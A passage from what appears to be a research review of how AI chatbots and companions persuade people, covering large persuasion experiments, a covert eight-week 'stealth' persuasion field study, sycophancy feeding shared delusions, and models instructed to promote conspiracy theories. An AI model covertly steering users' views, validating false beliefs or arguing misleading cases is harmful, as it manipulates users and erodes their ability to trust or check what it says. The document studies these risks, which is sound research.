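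The results may be hard to interpret when they appear. The model wrote new arguments in every conversation, and the warmer settings made it more sycophantic, so a warm version may have conceded points that a cold one would have defended. If the two versions prove equally persuasive, warmth could still have helped, but weaker arguments could have cancelled the benefit. Researchers could avoid this problem by letting the relationship form first, without discussing politics, and then having every chatbot present the same prepared case.

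### What chatbots achieve as strangers

Chatbots can change people's political opinions without having a relationship with them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported three experiments in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

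Talking to GPT-4o shifted opinions by 2.9 percentage points more than reading a 200-word message it had written, a 41% larger effect. For GPT-4.5, the effect was 52% larger. Some of the persuasive effect that people credit to a relationship may therefore come from being able to ask questions and get answers.

The researchers also randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies. Models told to provide facts and evidence were the most persuasive, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Models told to use deep canvassing, the method that had worked for Broockman and Kalla on doorsteps, did worse than those told only to be persuasive. This may be because a chatbot has no experiences of its own to share, but the experiments didn't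 test that explanation.

The most persuasive approaches also made the models less accurate. This matters for companion chatbots because a user who confides in one has little reason to check its facts.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders. Participants discussed one of ten UK policies by text for a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The human persuaders included world champion debaters, who had helped to choose the policies, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The table gives the shift in opinion, in percentage points, relative to a chat about an unrelated topic.

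| Persuader | Shift in opinion | How far ahead the AI was |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 9.7 | 4.2 |

The last row suggests that the AI's advantage came from the length and speed of its messages. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied within a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.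 The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well, and people were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false.

All of these persuaders were strangers to their audience. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that AI might not have the same advantage over someone people already know and trust, and cite the Outvote trial of texts between friends as a reason to think so. Their results show that a chatbot can be persuasive without a relationship, but not how much more persuasive a relationship would make it.

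### How quickly the effect fades

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked the same people for their opinions again. Among the 2,782 who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's small remaining lead is real but would be hard to notice in any one person.

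In a shorter follow-up to the 707-issue experiments, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If 40% of an effect remained each month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months, but the later study found 14%. So some of the change seems to last much longer than the rest, although the comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and different people.

In a small experiment, a chatbot's effect on people's moral judgements had not faded after two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. A chatbot then argued for leniency if someone's rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. Ratings that started above the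 midpoint fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and were 6.8 two weeks later. According to the abstract, the effects grew over those two weeks, but the difference between 7.0 and 6.8 was not statistically significant.

Even the lasting shift may not be entirely due to the chatbot. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people rate something a second time, and the chatbot always pushed in that direction. Ratings of the comparison scenarios stayed steady on average, but falls in high ratings and rises in low ones would cancel out in that average. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation.

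Fading also helps to explain why a clean test of closeness would need so many participants. Suppose a close relationship raised a chatbot's persuasive effect from 10 points to 12, and people's later answers typically differed by 20 points from those predicted by their earlier answers. A trial would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference straight after the conversation. If only 14% of that difference remained at the follow-up, the trial would need about 80,000 in each group. Researchers would have to keep the relationship going until the final measurement, or look for much larger effects.

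### The case that trust helps

A closer relationship may make a chatbot more persuasive because people are less guarded with someone who has helped them before and seems to be on their side. They discount what advertisers and campaigners tell them because they know what those sources want. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about research at the UK AI Security Institute, Gausen gives the example of an AI system that uses rapport, or what it has learned through the relationship, to persuade someone more effectively. The talk presents this as a possibility and doesn't measure it.

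A closer relationship could also matter a great deal by giving a persuader repeated chances, even if it made no single conversation more persuasive. Suppose each monthly conversation shifts someone's opinion by 10 points, and 40% of the total shift survives until the next one. The total reaches 14 points after the second conversation. After several months it levels off at about 17 points just after each conversation and 7 just before the next. By then, a single conversation with a stranger at the start would have almost no remaining effect.

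This calculation is generous because it assumes that the tenth conversation on a subject works as well as the first and that the chatbot argues openly every month. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that a chatbot that covertly worked its case into ordinary conversations over eight weeks shifted views by only 0.034 SD, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation.

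The best evidence that trust grows with use comes from the five-day trial of relationship advice by Akbulut and colleagues. Day by day, people felt closer to the chatbot and became more willing to accept and act on its advice. By the end, they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. People whose chatbot had no personal information about them, or remembered only their earlier conversations, also became less comfortable asking other people.

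These trends could mean that closeness makes people more receptive, but other explanations fit equally well. People also came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful during the week. They may have taken its advice because it had been helpful, as with Barnes's assistant bot, and would have done so without any affection for it. The trial can't separate these explanations, because people felt similarly close to all the versions of the chatbot it compared. It also measured willingness to follow advice about relationships, which people had come for help with, rather than whether they changed their minds about something they already had a view on.

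Other research suggests that people may follow a chatbot's advice even without a long relationship. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Lennart Luettgau and colleagues found that people who talked to an AI for 20 minutes about health, careers or relationships later reported following its advice. But those people wanted advice, and someone who asks what to do is easier to influence than someone who disagrees.

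### The case that the arguments do the work

In the 707-issue experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalised arguments were only slightly more persuasive than generic ones. The difference should have been much larger if a chatbot became more persuasive by knowing its user. The researchers put the person's opinion and reasons into the instructions, trained models on conversations that included personal data, or used a second model with access to that data to choose between possible replies. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point in any experiment.

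Changes unrelated to the individual user mattered more than personalization. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasive effect. For a small open model, having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies raised the effect from about 6 points to 9. A company that wanted to make its companion more persuasive would probably gain more from such methods than from collecting personal details.

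These experiments gave the models only a short statement of the person's views and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. A companion might know which friend someone admires, what they fear and which arguments have already failed, and that knowledge could be far more useful for persuading them than demographics.

In Akbulut and colleagues' trial, however, personalisation put people off at first, though this reaction faded as the week went on. After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing to take the chatbot's advice than the group whose chatbot had no information about them. The gap was slightly larger than the total rise in that group's willingness over the five days. One of the personalised chatbots had no memories to use yet, only instructions to personalise its replies, so those instructions may have caused the reaction.

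Seeming more human doesn't appear to be enough to make a chatbot more persuasive either. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, people rated it 7.5 points more humanlike, yet it became less persuasive. They felt 6.8 points less understood, but their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by nearly twice as much. This suggests information mattered more than rapport, although these limits changed several things at once.

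The results for human persuaders were similar. They said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the others. The persuaders chose their own strategies, so perhaps they turned to stories when they sensed that facts weren't working. But *Listen for a change?* randomised how well canvassers listened, and also found that being liked more didn't make them more persuasive.

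In Teng and colleagues' study, participants liked the persuasive chatbot about as much as a neutral one and found it no more convincing, yet they moved towards its moral views. So people can be influenced by a chatbot without especially liking it. The researchers take the similar ratings as a sign that people didn't notice the attempt to influence them, but they didn't ask participants directly.

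How well advice is justified also seems to affect whether people follow it. Akbulut and colleagues describe an experiment by Ethan Landes and colleagues that varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. People seldom adopted badly justified advice. This seems to conflict with the finding that false claims persuade about as well as true ones. Perhaps people can recognise a poor argument more easily than a false claim, since checking a claim takes information they may not have.

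The evidence that chatbots persuade through arguments is stronger than the evidence that they persuade through closeness, in large part because researchers have run very large experiments on arguments and almost none in which people had time to form a relationship. The evidence also can't rule out that arguments persuade people during a conversation while the relationship determines whether the conversation happens.

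### A companion built to please

A companion that tries to keep its user happy may seldom argue with them. Companies often train chatbots on human ratings, and people tend to give higher ratings to replies that agree with them. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which training chatbots to be more empathetic also made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories, give incorrect information and endorse users' mistaken beliefs.

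A friend who disagrees risks an argument, but sometimes changes the other person's mind. A chatbot that backs down when challenged loses that chance, so it would be bad at persuading people even if they trusted it completely.

A company could instruct a companion to promote a particular view. In the comparison with human persuaders, AI models with such instructions persuaded 48% of a policy's opponents to support it, compared with 24–34% for the human groups. Nobody has tested how well a model can promote a view while also trying to please someone over many months. Unlike someone arguing with a spouse, a user who dislikes being contradicted can change the companion's personality or start a new conversation.

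A chatbot can also influence people by confirming what they already think. In the experiment reported in *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), some people had to argue against their own opinion while an AI defended it. Arguing for the other side can make people reconsider, but hearing a seemingly knowledgeable chatbot support their real view appeared to discourage this. Others argued for their own view against an AI that disagreed, and they softened their position.

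Bayes' rule shows why an agreeable source is misleading. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that their colleagues are plotting against them, and believes a chatbot is three times as likely to agree if the suspicion is true as if it is false. Its agreement raises their estimate to 75%. If it agrees again the next day and they treat that as new evidence, their estimate rises to 90%. But if the chatbot would have agreed either way, its answers are not evidence of a plot, and the estimate should have stayed at 50%.

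Dohnány and colleagues are concerned about an extreme case, in which a user and a chatbot develop something like a *folie à deux*, the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. In their account, a user expresses a suspicion and the chatbot validates it, so the user states it with more confidence. This gives the chatbot more to agree with, and its next reply goes further. Someone who treats the chatbot as a close friend may be slower to question it.

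The evidence for this account is clinical and theoretical. Two of the researchers have seen similar patterns among patients with emerging psychosis or mania in British mental health clinics, and news reports describe other cases. These cases can't show how common the pattern is or whether the chatbot caused the delusion. The illness could come first, since someone who is becoming ill may talk to a chatbot more and bring it stranger ideas.

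The researchers also simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. Since no humans took part, this shows how the model responds to paranoid text and how it portrays a paranoid person, but not how real people behave. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence that treating a chatbot as human makes people's beliefs easier to shift. In a study they cite on general knowledge, changes in people's beliefs were more closely related to how intelligent they thought the chatbot was than to how conscious it seemed.

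If the account is right, closeness would strengthen the beliefs users already had. That would make companions harder to use for spreading one message to everybody, because each agreeable companion would reinforce its own user's opinions. Companions could still divide people further by telling those on each side that they were right.

### Opinions and actions

Friends had their clearest effects on actions people seldom object to, such as voting and sharing links. The same may be true of chatbots. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked 14,779 British adults to support one of eight causes, such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. Participants who agreed could go to a separate website and sign a real petition with their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share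 who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

Different strategies worked best for changing opinions and for getting signatures. An instruction to give information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for increasing support for the petition, but it raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and building up from small requests to larger ones raised it by 20.6. Combining all the strategies raised it most, by 23.7 points.

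Across 15 combinations of model and type of conversation, the effects on opinion and on signing were almost uncorrelated (0.05). Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18. Both figures are very imprecise because there were so few cases. With 15 cases, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.5. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes a correlation harder to detect. There is stronger evidence that opinion and action have different causes: in both experiments, learning new facts was associated with changes in opinion but not with signing.

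Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the additional signatures came mainly from existing supporters. Supporters need a reason to act now and someone to ask them, rather than new arguments.

A companion, like a close friend, would be well placed to ask its user to do something. It could help them make a plan, then check the next day whether they had carried it out. The user might also not want to disappoint it, although in the experiments on goodbyes, guilt didn't explain why people stayed. A relationship may therefore increase a chatbot's influence on what people do more than its influence on what they think.

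The trial of fundraising by AI offers some indirect support for this. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI increased donations by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave. This suggests that a persuader who wants a donation has to be present when people decide, as a companion often would be.

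A companion's tendency to agree makes it bad at converting opponents, but might then be an advantage. It could tell someone every day that they are right about a cause they already care about, and then ask them to sign, give or turn up, all without needing any skill at changing minds. However, the petition experiments didn't vary how close people felt to the AI, and signing a petition is much easier than most political action. Kirk and colleagues' trial did vary warmth, and its weekly donation task could provide a first test.

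## How often a companion would get the chance to persuade

In nearly all experiments on persuasive chatbots, researchers paid people to discuss a subject the researchers had chosen. At home, people choose what to talk about, and they may never mention the subject somebody wants to persuade them about.

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. People must first receive a message, which means coming across it and taking it in, and then accept it. If 5% of people receive an argument and 10% of those accept it, the argument persuades 0.5% of the population. A study that pays people to have a conversation raises the first figure to almost 100%, so it measures only the second step. Zaller also argued that people who follow politics closely receive the most messages but are the hardest to persuade, because they already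 have reasons for what they think.

A company could make its chatbot raise a subject whether or not it fits the conversation, but users would notice. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or sinus treatment. *The New York Times* covered it that month.

### Eight weeks of quiet argument

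*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla, reports a field experiment that covered both of Zaller's steps. The researchers built a general assistant resembling ChatGPT and emailed invitations to registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. To make the assistant familiar, they paid people to use it for four weeks on tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

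They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks and paid them for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. In the stealth group, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone. It could raise UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used the assistant without this instruction. At the end, one of these two groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation about UBI with a survey chatbot. Everyone else talked to the chatbot about autumn.

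The researchers chose UBI to make persuasion easy. Politicians seldom discuss it, so many Americans probably don't have firm opinions about it. It is also relevant to everyday conversations about jobs, money and AI.

| | Eight weeks of stealth | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes to UBI | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
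| Shift in support for paying every adult $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the chatbot's sentences naming UBI, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

The stealth effect is about as large as the average effect of a campaign advertisement on a candidate's favourability, but it is only just distinguishable from zero. The 1-point shift in support for the payment is not distinguishable from zero (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7 points).

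One open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of stealth persuasion, but the researchers measured the conversation's effect immediately afterwards, before it could fade. They cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later because the stealth effect was so small. In the British experiments, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect lasted a month. If the same share lasted here, the open conversation's effect would be 0.14 SD, still four times the stealth effect.

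### Why the effect was so small

The stealth assistant rarely had a chance to argue for UBI. It mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of conversations, or roughly two of the 65 or so that each person in that group had. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone to come across the subject, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the platform's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page for all three groups. By the end, 40% of the stealth group had still never had a conversation that mentioned UBI.

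Some people gave the assistant several chances to persuade them and others gave it none, so the mentions reached fewer people than they would have if spread evenly. If each of 65 conversations had a 3.4% chance of including a mention, only about 11% of people would have had none (0.966^65).

Some mentions were also too hedged to count as arguments, especially those against UBI, which often began by acknowledging its benefits. Being in the stealth group raised by 51 percentage points the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant clearly argued its assigned side. Dividing the assignment effect, 0.034 SD, by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 SD on the people reached, provided that the hidden instruction affected nobody else. If the hedged mentions also changed some minds, the true figure is lower. An open conversation had about five times this effect, so rarity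 alone doesn't explain the result.

Fading probably explains some of the rest, because the average person came across a mention of UBI only once every three or four weeks, leaving plenty of time for its effect to wear off. About a quarter of respondents had a conversation with an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before they completed the final survey. Among them, the corrected effect was 0.14 SD. This figure is only a guide, because these respondents weren't a random group; they had just been talking about something like work or money. If we take it at face value, rarity and fading each halved the effect, and the open conversation was still about two and a half times as persuasive as a recent stealth one.

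That remaining gap may arise because a couple of sentences in a conversation about something else can't contain many facts. In the British experiments, chatbots that made more factual claims were more persuasive.

Velez and colleagues offer further but limited evidence that the message was weak. They used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would provide. The top third of the stealth group by this prediction averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, yet the top third was no more persuaded. But if every persuasive conversation had the same effect, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD further than the bottom third, a difference too small for the experiment to detect reliably.

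Hiding the aim doesn't seem to have made the persuasion weak. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. It had a hidden instruction to argue to some of them that social media is good for mental health, and it gave the others a balanced account. The covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. After nine weeks the effect was no longer detectable. The subject and the comparison group differed from those in the main experiment, but a covert persuader evidently does much better when the conversation is certain to cover its subject. A companion would be in a similar position if its user returned to the same worry every evening.

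### What users noticed

The stealth group was somewhat more likely than the control group to say that the assistant was biased (by 0.12 SD) and that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD). They were also less willing to recommend the assistant or keep using it (both by 0.11 SD). But they trusted it about as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages, although the weekly payments gave them a reason to stay that ordinary customers wouldn't have. The researchers had told everyone beforehand that they might see persuasive material, which may have made people more alert to it.

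The open conversation made people feel more strongly that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. This increase was 1.55 SD, about twelve times the increase from the stealth instruction, while the effect on attitudes was about ten times as large. Secrecy therefore seems to have reduced persuasion and suspicion in similar proportions. A company could strengthen the effect by arguing longer or more often, but Velez and colleagues expect that this would make the attempt easier to detect. Someone attached to a companion might tolerate more bias than a person who can switch assistants without regret, but this experiment didn't include users with that attachment.

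### How often people talk about politics with chatbots

Users of the chatbot Claude seldom bring up politics, according to figures from Anthropic, the company that makes it. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week in late September, and its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives figures for Election Day. An earlier analysis of Anthropic's public data, *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, covers April and May.

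| When | What counted | Share of American Claude conversations |
|---|---|---|
| April–May 2026 | Politics and public records | About 0.5% |
| Late September | Politics, public policy or social issues, broadly | 5.75% |
| Late September | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Late September | Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
| Election Day | Politics, broadly | About 10% |
| Election Day | Elections or voting | More than 5% |

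The share of conversations counted as political depends heavily on the definition. Politics ranked 66th of 189 topics in the spring, level with home furnishing, but the broad September category was more than ten times as large because it included uses such as academic research on public policy and help with government services. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, about 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterms. Immigration came up in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%, so a covert campaign on either subject would have had even fewer openings than the one on UBI.

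Even if few conversations are about elections, a fair number of people can have one. Someone who has 65 conversations, each with a 0.51% chance of being about elections, has a 28% chance of having at least one on that topic. The true figure is probably lower, because political conversations, like the openings for UBI, are likely to be concentrated among certain users.

*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares several collections of chatbot conversations and finds that users who bring up politics ask for help much more often than they voice opinions. Many of the requests concern benefits, taxes, courts or official forms. Private chats also lack the audience that rewards people for showing off or expressing outrage on social media. In the spring data on Claude, only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

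These opportunities are rare, but some come when people are unusually easy to influence. The share of conversations about elections was about ten times as high on Election Day as in late September. Anthropic also found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in less prominent contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Campaign contact has also had more effect on ballot measures than on general elections. Someone who asks a chatbot to choose between two judicial candidates they have never heard of is already paying attention and open to persuasion.

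### What it costs to get someone talking

Political campaigns don't own a popular chatbot, so they have to pay people to start a conversation with one or advertise for volunteers. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated what this would cost per persuaded voter by dividing the cost of reaching one person by the chance that reaching them changes their mind.

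In Chen and colleagues' first survey experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees that state residents pay by about 13 percentage points. About five weeks later, each effect had shrunk to about 5 points, the figure Chen and colleagues used for their estimates.

The researchers assumed that video advertising costs $50 per thousand viewings, or 5 cents each. People watch advertisements less attentively at home than in a paid survey, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain and used the lowest answer, 1%. This reduces the effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05, or one persuaded voter for every 2,000 viewings, at a cost of $100.

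In a direct measurement of recruitment costs for chatbots, advertisements on Meta's platforms cost about $200 and produced 55 conversations. Including computing, each conversation cost $3.68. At one persuaded voter for every 20 conversations, that is about $74 per persuaded voter.

| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Online video advertisement | $0.05 | $100 |
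| Chatbot, unpaid volunteers from Meta advertisements | $3.68 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisements offering $1 to take part | $2.64 | $53 |
| Chatbot, members of a paid survey panel | $2.39 | $48 |

Chatbots look cheaper than advertising here only because Chen and colleagues cut the effect of advertising by 99% to allow for real-life conditions but didn't reduce the chatbot's effect at all. The median expert thought about 14% of the advertising effect would remain. With that figure, persuading a voter through advertising costs about $7, far less than with any of the chatbot methods. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, since the people recruited through Meta seemed less engaged than those on the survey panel.

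Low uptake also limits how many people a chatbot can persuade. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues calculate that if half of all American adults saw the advertisement, it would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes.

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues more broadly for caution in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). He calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says that getting people's attention is difficult and changing their views after that is harder still. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues that AI's success in experiments hasn't carried over to the outside world. The lack of visible effects is only weak evidence that nothing is happening, because nobody would notice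 a 1-point shift in opinion without a control group, and people who run covert campaigns don't publish their results.

### What people talk about with companions

A companion already has its users' attention. They come back on their own, so the company that runs it doesn't need to recruit them. Chen and colleagues put the computing cost of a conversation at about 5 cents. If one conversation in 20 persuaded someone, the cost per persuaded voter would be $1. This estimate is far too optimistic, since it assumes that users would sit through an openly persuasive conversation and that it would work as well as in a paid survey. The main cost to the company would probably be lost customers.

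A companion's chance to persuade, then, depends less on whether anyone is listening than on whether the right subject comes up. The best evidence comes from *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which shares its title with the survey described earlier. The study collected 4,664 chat sessions from 237 American adults who used Character.AI and agreed to share their histories. Emotional and social support appeared in 80% of sessions, romantic or intimate role-play in 68%, and role-play involving illicit or taboo scenarios in 31%. A single session can contain all three.

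The study didn't report a figure for politics, so its results don't show how rare political chats are. Participants also chose which chats to share and may have left out the most private ones. But other research has found similar patterns. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that when people used ChatGPT as a companion, the most common topics were role-play (43%) and mental health (24%). NYU Tandon's *Love, Power and Fantasy in the Age of AI Companions* describes intimate role-play and storytelling as the two main uses of Character.AI, based on 5.7 million of the platform's chatbots and thousands of Reddit discussions.

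A companion promoting a tax policy would therefore have to wait a long time or change the subject abruptly, but one arguing against a user's husband, doctor or medication would have an opening in most sessions. The scarcity that Velez and colleagues found applies to political subjects and does not necessarily limit a companion's influence over private life. Personal problems can also lead to political ones. In the UBI experiment, everyday money and work came up in 4.5% of conversations, more often than economic problems as such. Someone who has just lost a job may confide in a companion before anyone else.

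Once a subject does arise, a companion has more time to discuss it. The donated Character.AI sessions averaged about 100 messages. If users wrote half of them, they sent about 50 per session, compared with about five from participants in the first weeks of the UBI experiment. Long sessions leave room for the kind of sustained argument that worked in the open conversation, although users are unlikely to want one during a romantic scene.

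Companion users also reveal more information that a persuader could use. Zhang and colleagues found emotional distress in 61% of the most revealing conversations and suicidal thoughts in 18%. Users with fewer close friends and relatives said they disclosed more to chatbots. These users would be the easiest to reach on personal matters and have the fewest other people to consult, though the study didn't test whether they were easier to persuade.

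Trust might make each attempt at persuasion more effective. In the UBI experiment, people who trusted the assistant before the hidden argument began shifted their views by 0.060 SD, compared with 0.021 SD for those who didn't. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size (p = 0.38), so the result is compatible with trust having a considerable effect or none. Even the larger shift is small, and trusting a general assistant after four weeks is very different from loving a companion.

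Velez and colleagues acknowledge that they gave the assistant a deliberately restrained instruction and did not train it to persuade, as a determined company could. They also tested only one issue, and they would expect an even smaller effect on a more divisive one. Chen and colleagues, who studied single conversations, think chatbots will very likely become more persuasive as people come to trust them and form one-sided bonds with them. The UBI experiment offers little support for this prediction so far, but neither study included people who were already attached to a chatbot.

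Companions could also create chances to persuade by messaging first. There seem to be no good public figures on how often companion apps start conversations or on what subjects, but changes to the platform run by Velez and colleagues give some idea of the possible effect. After they added the news story and the suggested topics, new people encountered UBI roughly four times as fast as before, even though users still decided what to discuss. A companion that sends a message every morning could choose the subject itself, for example by asking how the job search is going, which would seem more kind than political.

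## From users to their friends, and one company behind many relationships

A chatbot can influence people who never use it if its users repeat what it tells them. Katz and Lazarsfeld described a similar two-step flow, in which opinion leaders pass on what they learn from the media. But people don't repeat everything they come to believe, so a chatbot that persuades its users won't necessarily influence their friends.

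### What a persuaded user passes on

Conspiracy theories are a useful test because people can half believe one and still be embarrassed to say so. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only those who answered between 25 and 75. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, typically for five to ten minutes, and the participant rated their confidence again.

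| Chatbot | Change in belief after arguments for the theory | After arguments against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-4o was about as good at creating false beliefs as at reducing them, and OpenAI's standard safeguards made almost no difference. Telling it to use only accurate arguments helped much more. When it had this instruction and was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't do so in about 15% of conversations, and often argued against the theory as it set out the facts. In the rest, it could still mislead people with true statements, for example by leaving out context.

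The last three models in the table were among the most advanced at the time, though newer ones have since replaced them. The fourth experiment also included GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against conspiracy theories despite the instruction to promote them, so belief fell by 14 points.

The false beliefs were easy to correct immediately. In the first experiment, a second conversation that rebutted the chatbot's false claims lowered belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. Outside an experiment, though, a misled user may never have that second conversation.

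People who trusted AI more at the start shifted further in both directions, while frequent AI users shifted less. Companion users are likely to trust AI and use it often, so it's hard to say whether they would be easier or harder to persuade than average.

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the proportion who would probably share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share a post opposing it rose by 22.2 points. When the chatbot argued for the theory, the proportion willing to share a supporting post rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, though none of these increases was statistically distinguishable from zero. With GPT-5.2, it fell by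 20.8 points.

When the model followed its instructions, arguing against a theory changed people's posts about three times as much as arguing for one, although both changed private belief by similar amounts. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are careful about what they share in public because spreading something false can damage their reputation. In support of this, the difference in posts was just as large among people whose beliefs hadn't moved towards the chatbot's position.

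Another possible explanation is that the people who like posting about a theory mostly supported it to begin with. After arguments against a theory, about as many people stopped supporting it in posts as started opposing it, so they may largely have been the same people changing sides. A chatbot arguing for the theory would then have few people left to convert and would have to get people to post who normally don't, which is probably harder.

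Either way, these were imaginary public posts, not conversations with friends. Someone who would never post a half-believed theory might mention it to their husband over dinner, where the risk of ridicule is smaller. The studies of voting also suggest that people are more influenced by those they live with. Nobody in these experiments reported what they later told family or friends.

Passing a belief on could matter even if most people keep it to themselves. Suppose each newly persuaded person persuades *r* others on average, where *r* is less than 1. One person persuaded by the chatbot then leads to 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, or 1/(1 − *r*), persuaded people in total. If *r* is 0.2 for a false belief and 0.6 for its correction, the totals are 1.25 and 2.5, so in this example tripling *r* doubles the number of people persuaded. These values are invented, since the experiment didn't measure whether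 the posts would have persuaded anyone.

### Passing statements between people and AI

A claim can also change as people repeat it, particularly if AI systems repeat it too. Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, tested this on the question of whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. They describe their results as preliminary.

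The experiment used a grid of 25 positions, each starting with a statement on one side of the question. In each of eight rounds, a new participant at each position saw the statements from neighbouring positions and the previous statement from their own. They chose the one they thought the group would most likely agree with, then rewrote it to fit the group's views better. Nobody knew which statements came from AI.

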